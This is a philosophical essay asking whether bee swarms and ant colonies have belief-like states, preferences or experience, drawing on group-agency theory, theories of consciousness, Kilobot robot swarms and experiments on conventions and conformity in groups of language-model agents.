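Another reply to the reductive challenge is that rules for individual insects leave out what different decision-making systems have in common. Bees dance, *Temnothorax* ants lead one another on foot, and neurons send electrical signals, but in models of all three, a lower threshold for deciding makes decisions faster and less accurate. The rules each insect follows can explain why this happens in a bee swarm or in an ant colony, but not why the two are alike. To explain that, we need to describe both as systems in which support for each option builds up until one option reaches the threshold.

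Explaining a choice only by the rules each insect follows can also leave out what different swarms have in common. For example, two of the Appledore swarms chose the good box even though their scouts had found a mediocre one first. A record of every dance would explain how each swarm reached its choice, but it could give the impression that the outcome depended on which bee danced when. Saying that swarms prefer roomy cavities adds that the outcome would probably have been the same if different scouts had gone out first.

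Philosophers often defend psychology against neuroscience in this way. Rupert does so when he explains why his argument does not rule out people's beliefs. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker asked him whether patterns in group behaviour might support group beliefs too. Rupert replied that these patterns are straightforward combinations of the members' psychological patterns, so they don't call for a new kind of explanation.

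A hiring committee's decision can plausibly be explained by its members' beliefs about the candidates, without attributing beliefs to the committee itself. This approach is less plausible for insects, because waggle dances, head-butts and tandem runs are as varied as the different brain processes that might underlie the same belief. If such variety is a reason to keep psychology when we study people, it is also a reason to keep some description of the colony as a whole.

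But that description doesn't have to mention attitudes. Colonies and brains could share a mathematical pattern without sharing beliefs or preferences, just as both share one with chemical reactions. The reply from generality shows that we need terms like support, inhibition and threshold, which apply to the colony and not to any one insect, but it doesn't show that we need "believes" and "prefers". In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) asks what makes a state cognitive and what evidence would show that groups have such states, and shared equations don't settle either question.

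The case for colony-level attitudes would be stronger if generalisations about what choosers want also held for colonies. Some do. For example, swarms and people both turn to another option when someone spoils their favourite. But others fail, since people and lone ants tend to take longer to choose when the options are similar, while *Temnothorax* colonies choose faster. This difference in timing doesn't show that colonies lack preferences, since we wouldn't deny that an animal had preferences just because it made hard choices quickly. It does suggest that colonies resemble other choosers more in what they choose than in how they choose.

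Whether attitudes explain more than rules therefore depends on the question. A beekeeper who wants to attract a swarm needs to know what kind of cavity swarms prefer, and can ignore how dances fade. Someone who wants to know why a swarm took off while still divided needs to know how scouts respond to a quorum. The preference is useful to the beekeeper because it summarises what swarms will do across many searches. A defender of the reductive challenge can accept this and still call the preference shorthand, but it describes a real pattern that is hard to see in a list of rules.

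### When a group disagrees with its members

Christian List and Philip Pettit have a different reason for treating some human groups as agents. Moen explains it in *Redundant Group Agency* with three people who vote on the propositions p, q and "p and q". Suppose three friends will rent a house only if it is big enough (p) and dry (q).

| | Big enough (p) | Dry (q) | Big enough and dry (p and q) |
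|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cat | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each friend is consistent, the majority accepts that the house is big enough and that it is dry, but denies that it is both. The friends could avoid this inconsistency by using the premise-based procedure, in which they vote only on whether the house is big enough and whether it is dry, then draw the conclusion that follows. The group would then judge that the house is both big enough and dry, although two of its three members disagree.

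With a third requirement, the group could even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose the house must also be quiet. Ann thinks it fails only on noise, Ben only on dryness, and Cat only on size. Each requirement gets two votes out of three, so the group accepts the house, although all three friends think it is unsuitable.

List and Pettit conclude that a group with a procedure like this can have judgements of its own. The members supply all the votes, but we cannot work out the group's judgement on a proposition just from what its members think about that proposition.

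Moen objects that members may not vote honestly. Ben thinks the house is big enough, but he doesn't want the group to rent a damp one. If he votes "no" on size, the group will reject the house, as he wants. It will also judge the house too small, although he and Ann both think it is big enough. To predict this, we need to know what Ben wants, and treating the group as an agent that forms sensible beliefs will mislead us. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) also rejects the idea that such groups are agents in their own right, and treats their actions as the result of combining individuals' intentions.

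Insect colonies differ from their members in another way. Most members of a swarm have no opinion for the group to override, whereas the friends already have opinions that their group overrides. Scouts also don't vote on separate propositions, and the colony doesn't infer a conclusion from premises.

The vote is therefore no direct reason to credit a swarm with judgements. The groups List and Pettit describe need a way to keep their judgements consistent, and a swarm has nothing comparable. When a divided swarm takes off, it corrects itself only because the flight fails and the bees have to cluster again.

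Moen's objection, however, is weak when applied to insects. A scout has to live in whatever home the colony chooses, so she has little to gain by misleading the others about a site. Her dance may be an unreliable guide to a cavity's quality, but this seems to be because scouts differ from one another rather than because they act strategically.

### What biologists should call it

Biologists disagree about how to describe what colonies do. In *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, Traniello and Avarguès-Weber (2023) recommend dropping the terms "distributed cognition", "distributed intelligence" and "swarm intelligence". Researchers borrowed these terms from fields such as computing and robotics, often without defining them clearly. Traniello and Avarguès-Weber also think few of the behaviours biologists call distributed cognition are really cognitive. An insect could perform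 a complicated task by following an innate routine.

They think "hive mind" may help journalists attract attention but is too vague to guide research. They make no recommendation about "collective mind", but it seems too vague as well. For individual insects, they prefer terms such as "emotion-like", which indicate a similarity to people without implying that the underlying processes or experiences are the same. "Belief-like" and "preference-like" have the same advantage when applied to a colony.

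They would keep "collective intelligence" and "collective cognition", which they use interchangeably, because biologists broadly agree on what the terms mean. They define collective intelligence as a group's ability to process information together and so complete tasks more efficiently and accurately than any of its members. This definition does not imply that the group has beliefs or preferences, and it makes a colony's intelligence depend on the task. *Temnothorax* colonies, for example, would show collective intelligence only when the choice between nests is hard, because lone ants do better than colonies when it is easy.

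## Whether a colony is one subject or many

If a colony has belief-like states of its own, its members may or may not have them too. The colony could be like a person, who has beliefs although her neurons don't, or like a court, which reaches a verdict while each judge also has an opinion. Philosophers who agree that bee colonies think disagree about which comparison fits, largely because they disagree about what a single bee is like.

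### What a single bee would have to be like

In 2014, Georg Theiner defined a group mind as one that has two or more other minds as parts. As Wilson explains, Theiner concluded that a beehive has no group mind, because a bee has no more of a mind than a neuron does. On this view, a hive's cognition is no more collective than a person's, since neither is made up of smaller minds.

If a bee has even a very simple mind, the hive meets Theiner's definition of a group mind. His claim that the hive is not a group mind therefore depends on bees having no minds at all.

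Wilson agrees that a colony is much like an organism, but he points out that the human groups philosophers care most about are also like individuals. Some philosophers even call these groups persons and treat the likeness as a sign that they might have minds, so it would be odd to count the same likeness against a hive. Wilson also thinks the hive does have minded parts, since he credits bees with limited intentionality. A bee's states can be much poorer than the hive's, both in what they are about and in the kind of attitude they involve. He therefore needs a bee only to represent something, such as the position of a flower, without believing anything.

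Huebner makes a weaker claim about colonies. As Wilson presents Huebner's view, a colony can have a minimal kind of mind because it carries out a few processes, such as deciding and monitoring, even though it lacks a person's full range of states. In his earlier dissertation, Huebner called a cognitive system made of other cognitive systems a "collectivity", and his examples included ant and bee colonies, basketball teams and jazz ensembles. He counted something as a cognitive system if it processes information and can be in some mental state, so a bee must be capable of at least one mental state, though not necessarily a belief.

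The evidence about individual insects favours Wilson and Huebner on this point. Isolated ants seem to remember and compare nests. A honeybee scout knows where her cavity is, returns to it, and loses interest if it gets worse. These insects seem to have belief-like states, which neurons do not have.

Theiner could reply that having a mind takes more than a few belief-like states, but a swarm's states are not much richer than a scout's. Although they cover more cavities, they serve a single task for a few days, whereas a scout can also forage and find her way home. It would be hard to find a standard for having a mind that the swarm meets and the scout doesn't.

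Theiner later gave scouts more credit in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, where he contrasts them with golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade. A single shiner is barely better than chance at staying in the shade. It just swims more slowly in dark water and keeps close to its neighbours. When a few fish reach a dark patch and slow down, the rest of the shoal turns towards them. The shoal can therefore follow changes in the light that no single fish can.

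Theiner argues that each scout has to be reasonably good at judging cavities, because the swarm mainly pools its scouts' imperfect estimates. He also describes scouts as ranking the sites. Few of them have seen enough sites to do that, but his argument requires only that a scout can judge one. This ability doesn't prove that a scout has a mind, but it does make the comparison between scouts and neurons a poor one.

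Theiner still thinks it is safe to say that bees lack joint intentionality, the ability to represent a goal as one that "we" are pursuing together. So even if a scout has attitudes about her cavity, she probably has none about what the swarm is trying to do.

### Attitudes at two levels

Suppose a swarm leaves for cavity A while one scout still favours cavity B. She dances for B until the cluster breaks up, and then flies to A with the others. If she and the swarm both have preferences, they have opposite ones. These can coexist, just as a citizen can vote for a party that loses an election. But if her own nervous system made her fly to A, it is unclear what the swarm's preference contributed.

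It helps to ask exactly what we want to explain:

- Why did she dance for B? She had inspected B and found it good. The swarm's preference for A doesn't explain her dance.
- Why did the swarm go to A? Many more scouts supported A. If she alone had changed her mind, the swarm would still have gone there. If enough of A's supporters had supported B instead, the swarm would have gone to B, even if she had danced exactly as she did.
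- Why did she end up in A? She warmed up when other bees piped, took off when they buzzed, and followed the crowd. The crowd went to A because of the support for it.

The bee's preference explains her dance, and the swarm's preference explains where the swarm went. Both preferences are relevant only when we ask why she ended up at site A. Even then, the swarm's preference affected her only through the behaviour of other bees, so it was not a separate cause in addition to their behaviour.

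Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, makes a similar point about wholes and parts in general. A table has no effects beyond those of its legs and top, but we don't usually think believing in tables is extravagant. A mug is also trillions of atoms, and both descriptions can be true. Likewise, if a swarm's preference consists in what its scouts are doing, we can accept the preference without adding a new cause. This answers the worry about competing causes, but it doesn't show that the swarm's state is a preference, since tables are also made of parts and have no preferences.

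The swarm's attitudes would also differ in content from those of its scouts. Roelofs discusses this in a chapter of *As colônias de formigas são conscientes?*, edited by Fonseca and Cichoski (2025). A scout may notice a cavity's temperature, height, colour, size and shape, but her dance conveys only its quality, distance and direction. The swarm therefore has information about more cavities than she does, but less detail about hers.

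A colony's preference is harder to separate from an individual ant's when one ant does most of the carrying, as may happen when a divided colony reunites. Once we have said that this ant favours the better nest, adding that the colony does too explains little more about that reunion. The colony's preference becomes useful again when we want to explain many reunions, each with a different ant doing most of the carrying.

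### What holds a colony together

If you have seen one flat and a stranger has seen another, perhaps no one has compared the two. Similarly, a colony can prefer one site to another only if its members' separate encounters with the sites are combined in something that counts as a single subject. Shared parentage, natural selection and common interests all help to unite a colony, but in different ways.

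Shared reproduction is the most obvious bond. In the same chapter, Roelofs suggests that the parts of a body typically have a common origin and are hard to separate. Honeybee workers have a common origin because they are normally all daughters of one queen. But they are much more loosely connected than the parts of a body, since each bee can fly away and come back.

Insects act as one decision-maker in choosing a home because they affect one another's behaviour, by dancing, leading, carrying and responding to a quorum. Common parentage is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. When a swarm leaves, thousands of its members' sisters stay behind in the old hive and play no part in the choice. Some *Temnothorax* colonies have several queens, so their workers have different mothers, but they can still move together to one nest.

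Natural selection helps explain why these interactions work so well. Friedman and Søvik (2019), in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, treat a colony together with its nest as the unit that selection acts on. Honeybee workers, for example, live for only a few weeks in summer, so a scout that inspects a cavity in May will be dead long before winter. Her preference for cavities that can hold a winter's honey therefore benefits the colony and not her. Colonies whose scouts had this preference would have survived more often and produced more swarms.

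This does not show that the preference belongs to the colony. A female Pacific salmon chooses the gravel where she buries her eggs, and dies before they hatch. Her offspring benefit from the choice, but if anything has a preference for gravel, she does. Selection on colonies explains the function of a scout's taste, and so what would count as a mistake, but it does not settle whether the scout, the colony or both have the preference.

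Selection has not removed all conflict within colonies. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's own son carries half of her genes, and a son of the queen carries a quarter of them on average. The son of another worker carries three-eighths if the two workers have the same father, and one-eighth if they don't. A queen usually mates with a dozen or more males, but suppose there are ten, each with an equal share of the daughters. The average for other workers' sons is then

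(1/10 × 3/8) + (9/10 × 1/8) = 0.15

A honeybee worker's genes do best if she lays eggs herself (relatedness 0.5), and better if the queen produces the other males (0.25) than if other workers do (0.15). Biologists use these figures to explain why workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. The colony ends up raising mainly the queen's sons, but partly because workers obstruct one another, so the outcome doesn't show that the colony is united in wanting it.

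House-hunting differs from egg-laying because the bees share an interest in a good home. Supporters of rival sites disagree because they have visited different places, not because they would gain from different outcomes. A colony could therefore act as one subject when it chooses a home and as many when its workers lay eggs. Even then, conflict doesn't rule out a single subject, since one person on a diet may want both to eat the cake and to refuse it.

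The fact that a swarm exists for only a few days is no reason to deny that it has preferences. An adult mayfly may live for only a day, and we wouldn't say this is too short for it to want a mate. A swarm is also a continuation of an existing colony, with the same queen before and after the move. The distribution of scouts among sites disappears once the colony has moved in, but its preference for roomy cavities remains.

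The colony keeps this taste because new workers grow up to respond to cavities and dances in the same way as the old ones. It does not keep it by memory, since nearly all the workers that chose its present home will have died by the time it swarms again. This likeness between generations makes the taste quite stable, but it also means that the taste may be little more than what the workers have in common, plus the rules by which they interact.

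### A colony divided between two nests

It is harder to say who has a preference when a *Temnothorax* colony is split between two nests. If the colony's preference depends only on where its ants are now, an evenly divided colony has none. But if a preference is a lasting disposition, like a sleeping person's preference for tea over coffee, the colony may still prefer the better nest, because its ants tend to reunite there when the nests are close enough.

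A divided colony could therefore have a standing preference for certain kinds of nest without a settled view about which of its two nests to live in. If the nests are identical, that standing preference may not favor either one. The colony could still be disposed to reunite in one nest, since divided colonies sometimes do so even when neither nest is better.

We could also say that there are now two subjects. Ants in each nest can send out scouts, respond to a quorum and move their half of the colony, so each half may have belief-like states of its own. The colony as a whole is less able to have them, because what ants learn in one nest affects the other only if some of them walk across. It is natural to speak of one colony with a divided population if many ants go back and forth, but if none do, the two halves are effectively separate colonies.

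There may be no precise number of crossings at which two subjects become one. In another chapter of Fonseca and Cichoski's collection, Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson consider a fictional mind made of a central computer and linked robots. When information passes between the computer and a robot, it can be unclear whether two minds are communicating or one mind is aware of its own states. They conclude that minds may not always be separate, countable things. Similarly, when an ant leads a nestmate from one half of a colony to the other, there may be no fact about whether she is connecting two subjects or two parts of one.

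Biological definitions do not settle the question either. If a honeybee swarm splits in the air, the part without the queen is not a viable colony, but it can still head towards the cavity its scouts support. If whether a group can have a preference depends on how its members interact, the queenless part might have one while it stays in the air.

### Experience

The definition of a belief-like state doesn't require a colony or an insect to experience anything. Friedman and Søvik note that an image shown too briefly for us to notice can still affect what we do. Philosophers call experience, such as what it is like to taste salt, "phenomenal consciousness."

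Huebner argues that mental states require neither felt experience nor self-consciousness. Søren Overgaard and Alessandro Salice disagree with him about belief. Overgaard (2019) argues in *Can groups believe that p?* that a state counts as a belief only if its owner is disposed to make a conscious judgement with the same content. If the Barcelona football team is not conscious, it literally believes nothing. The same would be true of a swarm or a bee that isn't conscious. But their argument concerns belief in the full sense, so such a swarm or bee could still have belief-like states.

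Douglas Hofstadter imagined a conscious colony in "Ant Fugue", a dialogue in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). An anteater describes conversations with his friend Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. She replies through changes in her ants' trails, although no ant understands what she is saying. The same ants once formed a colony with a different personality, but a flood scattered them and they regrouped as Aunt Hillary. So in the story, who she is depends on how the ants are organised, not on which ants they are.

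Prospect's *What it's like to be an ant* (2021) describes three responses to such a colony that Hofstadter later discussed with Dennett. The reductionist thinks a colony is only the sum of its ants, and the holist thinks it has an identity of its own. The third response, borrowed from Zen, is to refuse to choose between them. The dialogue makes a conscious colony easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one exists, since no real colony can hold a conversation.

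Eric Schwitzgebel uses imaginary insects to make a more direct argument. *Antarean Antheads* (The Daily Ant, 2017) describes his huge, friendly aliens, whose heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system. If we had talked with these aliens for years and then learned about the insects, it would be hard to conclude that the aliens felt nothing.

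Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that we are prejudiced against conscious beings whose parts are spread out. Materialists think that everything, including consciousness, is physical. Schwitzgebel claims that the United States has all the kinds of properties that they usually associate with conscious beings. He also imagines intelligent aliens made partly of insects, which weaken the objection that a colony can't be conscious because it is made of insects. But we would think these aliens conscious because of how they talk and act, and real colonies do nothing comparable.

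Some philosophers and scientists deny that one conscious being can be part of another. Hilary Putnam included such a rule in his account of pain so that a swarm of bees would not count as feeling pain. As Roelofs explains, Ned Block objected that the rule might also exclude a pregnant woman, or someone with a conscious parasite.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information. A system is not conscious if one of its parts integrates more information than it does, or if it belongs to a larger system that integrates at least as much. Under this theory, a colony and its ants could not all be conscious.

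List (2018) uses this theory in *What is it like to be a group agent?* to argue tentatively that group agents such as corporations are not conscious. He accepts that they are agents, so he does not think agency requires experience. Kramer replies in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious.

Friedman and Søvik suggest that the same theory may support the view that ant colonies are conscious, because a working colony integrates more information than the same ants kept apart. But under Tononi's rule, a conscious colony must also integrate at least as much information as each ant's brain does. Nobody has calculated these amounts for real colonies or ants. If a colony integrated more than each of its ants, the ants would not be conscious, and Theiner's view that a colony is one subject made of mindless parts would be right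 about experience.

Roelofs rejects the rule and thinks a colony could share its members' experiences. Suppose many ants notice that food is short and signal to others to forage. Each ant's experience of the shortage would be mixed with experiences particular to her, such as the smell of the trail ahead of her. In the colony, the experiences of the shortage would reinforce one another and blend into something like hunger, while the individual details would fade. This describes what a colony's experience might be like if both ants and colonies are conscious, but it is not evidence that either is.

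Friedman and Søvik use colonies to test theories of consciousness, without taking a position on whether colonies are conscious. Theories that tie consciousness to particular brain structures rule colonies out. Other theories are harder to apply. Some focus on rhythms of brain activity, for example, and colonies have rhythms of collective activity too, though slower ones. Another theory holds that an animal has experiences if it has a unified model of its surroundings from its own point of view. This theory was meant to cover insects, but it is unclear whether it covers colonies, because it requires the animal to combine information centrally and does not define "centrally".

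They also propose an experiment on emotion. Shaken honeybees are more likely to treat an ambiguous cue as bad news, which some researchers regard as a sign of a negative emotional state. Experimenters could train a colony to forage more after one cue and less after another, then disturb it and present a cue in between. If it foraged less than an undisturbed colony, anyone who infers emotion from individual bees' behaviour would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the colony.

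Friedman and Søvik conclude that we must either accept that colonies are conscious or admit that current theories of consciousness are inadequate. Their test can show that theories conflict or are too vague to apply. But it can't show which theories are correct, because nobody knows whether an ant colony is conscious.

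## What the insect case shows about systems of many AI agents

Engineers have built robots that choose between sites roughly as honeybees do. Biologists have to work out what rules scout bees follow, but the engineers wrote their robots' rules. Robots are therefore a good test of whether anyone needs to mention a swarm's preference once the rules are known.

### Robots that follow the bees' rules

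In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm* (2023), March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues put 35 Kilobots in a round arena 40 cm across. Kilobots are small robots that move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages with neighbours up to 7 cm away. The robots followed a simplified version of List, Elsholtz and Seeley's model of scouts, without stop signals. Each robot was either uncommitted or "dancing" for one of two sites, and a coloured light showed which. A robot danced for 10 time steps for the better site and 7 for the worse one. It then became uncommitted, and could discover a site for itself or copy its neighbours. A setting called λ controlled how much robots relied on their neighbours.

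In the harder version of the task, an uncommitted robot that ignored its neighbours had a 40% chance of finding the worse site in each step and a 20% chance of finding the better one. Without copying, support for the two sites should be in the ratio 0.4 × 7 to 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 to 2 in favour of the worse site. The real swarm did usually favour the worse site when λ was 0. At 0.3 the two sites were equally likely to lead, and at 0.6 or above the better site usually had more than twice the support of the worse one. Copying helps because a robot that dances for longer has more time to attract followers. These frequencies are rough because there were only five runs at each setting.

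This swarm's arena contained no actual sites. A site's quality was a number in the program, robots discovered sites by random draw, and the swarm did not go anywhere after choosing. The swarm therefore had no belief-like state about the sites, because there was nothing for such a state to track. With enough copying, it did have a stable disposition to favour the better site, which looks like a preference-like state, but it is hard to see what outcome it could have preferred.

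Robots that search for real targets would be more like bees. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, compared two rules for large groups of robots that look for the best target in an area and then move to it. The first rule added a quorum to a honeybee model that includes inhibition. It tended to favour nearby targets, since robots find these sooner and return sooner to recruit others. The second rule delayed robots that came back from nearby targets and made robots that supported distant targets signal more often. It was slower, but 57% more accurate when the best target was harder to evaluate.

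An engineer can explain these results from the rules alone. But a person supervising several groups of robots has no time to follow every message, so it helps her to know that a group tends to prefer nearby targets, just as it helps a beekeeper to know what cavities swarms like.

### Groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. Nobody writes out the rule the agent follows, so researchers have to discover its dispositions by experiment, as biologists do with ants, though they can put an agent in exactly the same situation thousands of times.

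*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents playing a naming game. In each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a group. Even so, the groups settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds.

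When the only letters were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, but groups tended to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with one model, Llama 3.1. An agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But it did not treat the two letters quite alike, and the difference was largest after two mismatches:

- An agent that had played M and then Q, and met the other letter each time, chose M next 85% of the time.
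- An agent that had played Q and then M, and met the other letter each time, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

If agents treated the two letters alike, these figures would be equal. By the third round, the overall chance of choosing M had risen from 51% to 56%. Each extra M made the next agent to play M more likely to find a match, so M's lead grew.

The members were therefore biased in how they responded to certain histories, though not in their first choices, and an agent gets a history only by having partners. This fits the social manifestation thesis, which holds that individuals show some traits only in groups. It is a good reason to test the group, but it doesn't give us reason to think the group has a mind. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so how the bias arose matters more than which letter the group settled on.

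Groups can also reverse their members' preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of 24 agents, 1,000 times for each of eleven word pairs. Interaction strengthened some biases, created others and overturned others. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", agents based on all four models started with nearly the same tendencies, but groups based on two of the models favoured "her" and groups based on the other two favoured "his".

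Larger groups were more predictable. Early luck often decided which word won in a small group, but in a large enough group the same word won every time the group settled on one. The size needed ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Whether a group has a stable disposition to choose one word can therefore depend on its size.

Discussion can shift judgements too. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models reasoning alone and in groups of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone.

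### Groups that go against their members

A group can even get stuck on an opinion that its members are inclined against. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked with groups of 50 agents. They repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others supported, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the agents' choices:

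P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the chance that an agent supports the first opinion. m is the group's current balance, from −1 if nobody supports that opinion to 1 if everybody does. β is how strongly agents follow the majority, h is their own bias, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent supports the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group tends to move towards it. But if only 5% of the group supports it, m is −0.9 and an agent's chance of supporting it falls to 4%. The group then stays with the second opinion, even though its members would favor the first in an evenly divided group. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups based on the model Gemma 3 27B could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

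In one trial, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. The group adopted the newcomers' opinion and kept it after they left. Two groups of identical agents can therefore hold opposite opinions because of past events that no agent remembers. The researchers call this collective memory.

The bee equations also allow a swarm to stay with a site after another has become slightly better. But real scouts inspect the sites, so the swarm's state depends on their quality. These AI agents relied only on their own leanings and one another's opinions. The group's state reflects past pressure rather than the facts of the issue, so it is a poor candidate for a belief-like state about that issue.

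### What a test of one agent can predict

Testing a single agent can predict a group's behavior well if the test puts the agent in the situations it will meet in the group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers also gave single agents the same prompt, 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number that had shared the post.

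These measurements closely predicted how the networks behaved. Simpler measurements did not, because the agents responded to more than the proportion of accounts that had shared a post. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, but when 20 out of 100 had, the chance that an agent would share it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

Predictions that averaged over the number of accounts each agent followed usually overestimated how far a post would spread. But in a sparse network, they missed a cascade in which a post about gun rights reached most of the agents. Most agents there followed only a few accounts, and an agent that followed three had an 82% chance of sharing this post if one of them had shared it, while the averaged figure was 45%.

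A test of an isolated ant carrying brood, or of an agent choosing its first letter, can be accurate and still tell us little about the group, because a scout in a colony and an agent with a history are in different situations from the ones tested.

Inferring what the members are like from what the group does is also risky. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used about 600 agents to repeat an experiment in which people on a network had repeatedly chosen whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Cooperation again fell early and then levelled off, but the agents were much more alike than the people. On a grid network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points for agents and 17 for people. The agents also differed from people in how they responded to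 their neighbours' choices. Even the match in overall cooperation is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had picked the model that came closest out of nine.

### More than a collection

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if they respond differently from one another.

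One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its parts:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(X now; V next) over all agents

V is the group's total error, X is one agent's guess, and I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than we would expect from adding up the information from each guess. A staircase light with a switch at each end shows how this is possible, because you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on.

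Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions, and S tended to be positive in all of them. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Agents took on more distinct roles when Riedl gave them personas. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, small sets of agents began to predict the group's future error. But three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, and the groups were not significantly more successful at the task.

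Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from such results, because processes as simple as contagion can produce the same structure. The measure is relevant to whether a group is integrated enough to count as one subject, but it doesn't show whether that subject would have beliefs or preferences.

### Who has the goals

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List describes organised groups such as firms as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. He argues that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. He treats successfully interpreting something as an agent as only evidence of agency, because a real agent must also have the right states for representing the world and motivating action. Workers on strike do not automatically form a group agent just by acting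 together.

List notes that research on multi-agent systems has mostly concerned how agents interact, and less often whether the whole system is an agent. His account suggests that the actions of a system of AI agents depend on what its members do, just as a firm's actions depend on its employees. Its designers also influence what it does, but they and their attitudes are not part of it, so its goals could differ from theirs.

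By List's test, the groups that settled on M were probably not agents themselves, since the responses of individual agents explain the result. A group that kept a plan, replaced members that failed and found new methods when the old ones stopped working would be a better candidate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation in which the research organisations METR and Redwood Research ascribed shared aims to many OpenAI agents acting together. A description of this kind can be true because each agent has the aim, because the group has it, or both.

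Much of the later debate is about responsibility. List proposed that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers design it to be a moral agent or someone agrees to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the first condition is too demanding, and that the second works only where we already have grounds for holding a group responsible. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems could be blameworthy.

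### A decoy test for agents

Decoys changed which of two nests isolated ants preferred, but they didn't change colonies' preferences. Researchers could make the same comparison with AI agents. Suppose the agents must choose a flat for a client. Flat A is cheap but far from her work, and flat B is close but expensive. One decoy is as close as B but costs even more, so it is a worse choice than B. A second decoy is as cheap as A but even farther away.

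Experimenters would first adjust the rents until a single agent chose A and B about equally often. They would then offer it the two flats alone, with the first decoy, and with the second, starting afresh each time. They would also have to shuffle the list, because in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), putting a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 90 percentage points more likely to choose it and Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 points less likely. The descriptions should also be equally prominent, since *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) examined the effects of default options, suggestions and highlighting.

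Adding an option can change how even a single AI system weighs the existing ones. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, an online model that reads a text and gives a probability for each label on a list. It measured how adding a third label changed the odds between the right label and its strongest rival. Every kind of added label changed these odds, typically by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject changed them, though it received almost no probability itself. A label similar to the rival drew probability away from the rival, whereas a classic decoy makes the option it resembles more attractive.

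When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels made almost no difference. This resembles the threshold rule in ants. But the model picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often with this method, so this kind of consistency can come with lower accuracy.

To test groups, experimenters would need a rule for when a group has chosen, such as 70% of its agents supporting one flat. They should count groups, not agents, because agents in the same group influence one another. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 groups in each condition. They might also have to adjust the rents again, because a group can amplify a slight preference until it nearly always chooses the same flat, which would hide a decoy's effect. Some groups may never choose. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024),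 groups of 50 agents always reached full agreement with some models and never did with others.

| Effect of decoy on single agent | Effect on group | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its choice | None | The group is more consistent than an agent doing the whole job alone, as with ants |
| None | Changes its choice | The inconsistency comes from how the agents interact |
| Changes its choice | Changes its choice | The group may be passing on its members' bias, or may have one of its own |
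| None | None | Both are consistent in this task, though a simple fixed rule could explain that |

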